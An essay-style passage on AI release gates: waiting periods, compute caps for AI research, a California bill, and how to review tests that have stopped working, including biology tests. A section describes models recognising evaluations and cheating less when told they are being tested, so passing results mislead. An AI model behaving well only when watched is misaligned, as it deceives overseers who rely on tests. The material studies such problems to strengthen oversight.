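Waiting a few extra weeks makes a model safer only if someone uses the time. Anthropic's pledge, as Häggström quotes it, restricts what the company does with the model but does not require any tests during the 14 days, so a company could honour it by leaving the model unused.

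annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that fills the time. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model's weights. For a set number of days after that, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period might start at ten days and rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory.

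A longer waiting period lets testers do more. A 14-day wait includes only ten working days, half of what is considered appropriate for most outside evaluations under the EU's code of practice. A 60-day wait would leave time to follow up on a worrying result.

Because the rule would allow hacking tests from the first day, the developer would still need to check the test environment before starting.

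Someone also needs the power to extend the wait if the tests go badly, as the FDA can by putting a drug trial on hold. If a model's wait ended automatically on day 60, a bad result on day 59 would not stop the release. Amodei's agency could fill this role if it can lengthen the wait for a particular model as well as for the whole industry.

The rule must also specify which models have to wait. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a company could make a large improvement in many small steps without ever triggering the rule. annawang avoids this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. Training a version further would not count as using it, partly because banning further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

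Enforcement is harder. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could secretly run the new model on unmonitored computers. To verify even a simple wait, an auditor would need a fairly complete picture of what all the company's chips were doing.

### Limiting computing power for research

If auditors have to track the chips anyway, a government could directly limit the computing power companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that no more than 15% of a company's computing power should go to making models more capable, down from 64% in their illustrative example. The rest could serve customers or support safety research. The company would log every job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

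They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, by a year. That is about three times the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait, although the two delays are measured to slightly different endpoints. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, helps show why a cap could be so effective. In this formula, progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Cutting research computing power from 64% to 15% of the total multiplies the second term by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52, so progress would fall to roughly half its previous speed even if labour stayed the same. It would probably fall further, because AI systems that do research need computing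 power too.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, after accounting for the extra computing power a company would buy to run faster researchers' experiments. If Tadepalli is right, limiting access to the newest model would not address a large cause of the acceleration.

A cap on AI R&D compute works from the first day, while a required wait before deployment matters most once AI does nearly all the research and each new model makes a big difference. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar to waits or slightly better, and says using both would be ideal. If one is much easier to introduce, the post recommends pushing for that one.

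The hardest part of a cap is deciding what counts as capabilities research. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work towards the cap, which closes a loophole but also restricts some safety research.

Companies may also be able to improve safety without cutting capabilities research much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety from either its customers or its research. In one scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking computing power from customers, and taking more of it early on, reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

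Those percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. Gan's regulator must also meet a deadline for every advance in capability, so the model mostly rules out the long delay that supporters of a cap want. The model is useful for showing that the computing power given to safety matters as well as the date when a dangerous AI model arrives. A cap that moved all computing power to customers would slow progress but produce no extra safety research.

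### California's attempt to combine them

A California bill, SB 27, introduced on December 8, 2026, would impose a research cap and a waiting period from April 2027. It does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the number of days for the waiting period. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) strongly support the bill but find serious gaps in it. They have advised one of its sponsors.

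The wait would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just below that limit can probably beat an older, larger one. A company could use the smaller model for research without waiting, and perhaps avoid the cap in the same way. Independent checks of computing use would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would depend heavily on the companies' own figures, and the bill would let each company choose how to measure its computing power.

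### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI has proposed requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing an agreed limit on ability. This has two advantages over a fixed wait. If progress doubled in speed, developers would reach the limit sooner, but the check would still come before the more dangerous model. And because the limit would apply to every developer, a careful company would not have to stop alone.

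But someone has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, so the proposal brings back the problem of unreliable tests. Lifland prefers caps to such rules and thinks disputed judgements about risk are unavoidable for now. An auditor can count days or chips without knowing how to measure whether a model is hiding its reasoning, so a wait or a cap is easier to start with, though both would also slow down models that turn out to be harmless.

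## Recognising a gate that no longer works and moving it

A test can become too easy, a waiting period too short, or a cap too loose. Whoever sets a gate should also set a date to review whether it still works, and review it sooner if there is a serious incident. AI models change every few months, so their gates probably need review at least twice a year. The reviewer should have no stake in the release schedule.

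The reviewer first lists every product since the last review, including failed, repaired and unreleased ones. The reviewer then compares the test result for each exact version with what happened in use. This comparison can also suggest better tests. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a case where monitoring shows that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand it, which would be a reason to test the code's readability.

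### Five signs of failure

The next step is to look for five signs. Someone has to start keeping the records well before the review.

| Sign | Record that would show it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every product passes | All test results, including those for abandoned versions | Companies prepare well because they fear failing |
| Harm appears that the test did not predict | Incident reports matched to the exact version and its results | Even a good test misses some faults |
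| Incidents occur before the gate | A dated log of incidents at every stage | A one-off lapse with a simple fix |
| Results arrive too late to change a decision | Dates of each test, result and decision, and any change made | The results gave no reason to change anything |
| Activity shifts to a stage without a gate | Amount of use at each stage, and the safeguards running there | The other stage really is safer |

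A gate that seems to have stopped working may have an innocent explanation, which a reviewer can often check. If every product passes a test, for example, the products may all be safe. The reviewer can run the test on an old version of a product that later caused harm. If that version passes too, the test probably isn't catching many unsafe products.

The dates of testing and release help show whether a test could have changed anything. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that did. SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its first findings on October 30. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all, then released the model on November 17. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so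 the change added a second layer of protection. If SecureBio had held this finding until its final report on November 13, OpenAI would have had only four days to respond before the release.

A shift in activity is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong at the gate itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters for eleven months. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A log of which safeguards were running on which traffic would probably have revealed it much sooner.

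### How biology tests stopped separating models

Quick tests of biological knowledge were useful while models did badly on them. A model that can't answer questions about growing a virus is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model could do so, because the beginner still has to succeed in a laboratory. Once every new model scores well, the test no longer separates harmless models from dangerous ones.

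Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was checking whether its models could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that threshold to need only ordinary protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

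None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic noted that models take longer to assess as they get closer to the threshold, so waiting for a clear answer could have meant a long delay. Instead, the company released the model with stronger protections, including filters that scan conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about weapons. It said it might remove these protections if it found the model didn't need them.

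The tests did not become much clearer. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models now passed most of the quick, easy biology tests it could run, and that the science of evaluation could not settle such cases. It also admitted that its uncertainty was a weak argument for industry-wide action. By September, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the newer model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

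The precaution looks sensible in hindsight, at least for the later models. It also let Anthropic practise using the protections before it was sure it needed them. But other developers can't copy this approach if their only available protection is to stop.

### What developers rely on in 2026

Tests of AI research ability have also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread complicated instructions, and the results roughly fitted the existing trend.

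By September, METR was relying mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. An outsider can learn a lot this way, but only if the company gives complete and accurate answers.

Staff surveys are another source of evidence, though a weak one. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one in its February risk report. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer choices.

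Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 notes that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that limited its usefulness for developing novel weapons. A shared weakness is real evidence, but many modest improvements can add up to a large one. Each new model should therefore be compared with the last one assessed in full.

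In November, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which roughly means AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because only the system card's is about a single model. The filing shows that a company can reach a danger level that its tests of individual models don't detect.

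Developers are also writing new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published, which is a good way to keep the answers out of the model's training data. But 21 results are too few to justify blocking a product, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

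### When models recognise tests

A harder test may not help if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Models increasingly detect tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its November model showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to check whether Mythos 5.2 recognised when it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, this recognition appeared to affect a real choice, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A gatekeeper needs that estimate because a test is still useful if the model recognises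 it but behaves as it would elsewhere.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, sometimes adding a sentence saying the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If a gate allowed a cheating rate of up to 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass with the sentence and fail without it. These numbers are tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used one task.

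A gate that relies only on behaviour in tests can let a dangerous model through if the model recognises that it is being tested. A good result should therefore not be enough for approval. The developer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as tests of whether its containment can be broken and monitoring of its real work for a small group of staff. A bad result still deserves attention, although the model may have broken a rule because it thought the situation wasn't real.

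### Who may move a gate

These suggested rules make it easier to tighten a gate in an emergency than to relax it.

| Change | Who may decide | Evidence needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | Any senior safety reviewer | One credible incident or an unexplained result | 60 days, then a full review |
| Relax | The board or regulator, after outside review | Good outcomes where the danger could have appeared | Up to a year, then back to the stricter rule unless renewed |
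| Replace a test | The board or regulator, after outside review | Old and new tests run on the same products | Until the next review |
| Retire a gate | The board or regulator, after outside review | Proof that the danger has gone or that another safeguard covers it | Indefinitely, with continued monitoring |

The 60-day limit keeps emergency rules from accumulating. The evidence for relaxing a gate should resemble the engine reliability records that let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest suitable airport.

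Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same procedure applies whether a change tightens or relaxes the policy. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes.

The reasons on that list are sensible but don't always justify the new rule. For example, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 to leave more time for thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped its sixfold margin in effective compute because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. These are good reasons to doubt the old rules, but they don't show that the looser ones were safe.

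The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold may have a reason to say it hasn't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's concern that its earlier policy created this incentive, because crossing a threshold could trigger expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund think the new reports improve transparency but still rely largely on Anthropic assessing itself. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not assess whether they worked.

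An expiry date alone may change little, as the spaceflight ban showed. For a safety test, a better rule would be that a pass stops counting after a certain date unless someone shows that the test still works. The people who want to release the product then have a reason to produce the evidence.

Running old and new methods side by side is a good way to get that evidence. Anthropic has a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of finding them at least as well as all the bounty's participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, and declared the goal complete in October. Setting the standard first made it harder to choose a flattering one later, although Anthropic still judged the result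 itself.

### Acting early when rules are hard to undo

Experts in all eight fields that Microsoft compared agreed that early design choices are difficult to scale down or undo. One of them, Stewart Baker, said these choices often reflect the "DNA" of the moment when people made them. This is a reason for caution, because an industry could spend decades running a test that its founders picked in a hurry. But the finding is a judgement by invited experts and doesn't measure how often rules change.

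A decision to delay requiring tests or approvals can also be hard to reverse, as it was in spaceflight. How soon a rule changes depends largely on who can rewrite it. The NIH revised its genetic engineering guidelines far sooner than Congress dropped the animal testing requirement from drug law.

An early gate is easier to justify if officials can change the test without a new law. Microsoft's experts on genome editing and nanoscience found it hard to set risk thresholds before knowing how someone would use the technology. For AI, this favours starting with security and containment, which matter for almost any use, and waiting longer to set limits on particular abilities.

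### An example with ten versions

Suppose a company has released ten versions of an AI assistant. Before each release, it tested that version on 100 simulated jobs, and it would have blocked any version that took more than five harmful actions. Staff later searched the records of each version's internal and public use and found serious incidents involving four of the ten versions.

| Version | Harmful actions in the test | Days from result to release | Serious incident |
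|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 28 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | After release |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | None |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | Internal use, before the test |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | None |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | Internal use, before the test |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | Internal use, before the test |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | None |

Because all ten versions passed, the reviewer knows what happened to each one. Four were faulty, and the test missed them all. A test that caught 80% of faults, like the late test in the earlier cost calculation, would miss all four only about once in 600 times.

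The scores improved while incidents became more common, perhaps because newer versions detected the test. But this pattern is weak evidence on its own, because if four incidents fell at random among ten versions, at least three would fall in the last five about a quarter of the time.

Three of the four incidents happened before the test, so even a perfect test at release would have come too late to prevent them. The last two test results arrived only one or two days before release, leaving almost no time for repairs.

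The reviewer decides that a bad score can still block a release, but a good score no longer counts in a version's favour. The company also adds a gate before internal use. Staff must first try to break out of the environment the assistant runs in. If they can't, a small group may use the new version for two weeks while the company monitors everything the assistant does.

The company also writes a new test based on records of real work. Because it has kept the old versions, it can try the test on all ten immediately. The reviewer decides in advance that the test must flag at least three of the four faulty versions and no more than one of the other six. A test that flagged versions at random would meet that standard less than 5% of the time.

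The engineers already know what went wrong, though, so they may have built the new test around those faults. The reviewer therefore has them run both tests on the next five versions before a pass on the new one can count towards approval. After a year, passes on the new test will stop counting unless it still works.

The reviewer should not let the company drop the two-week trial just because all five versions got through it without an incident. Even if 20% of versions had a serious fault, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of these five did.
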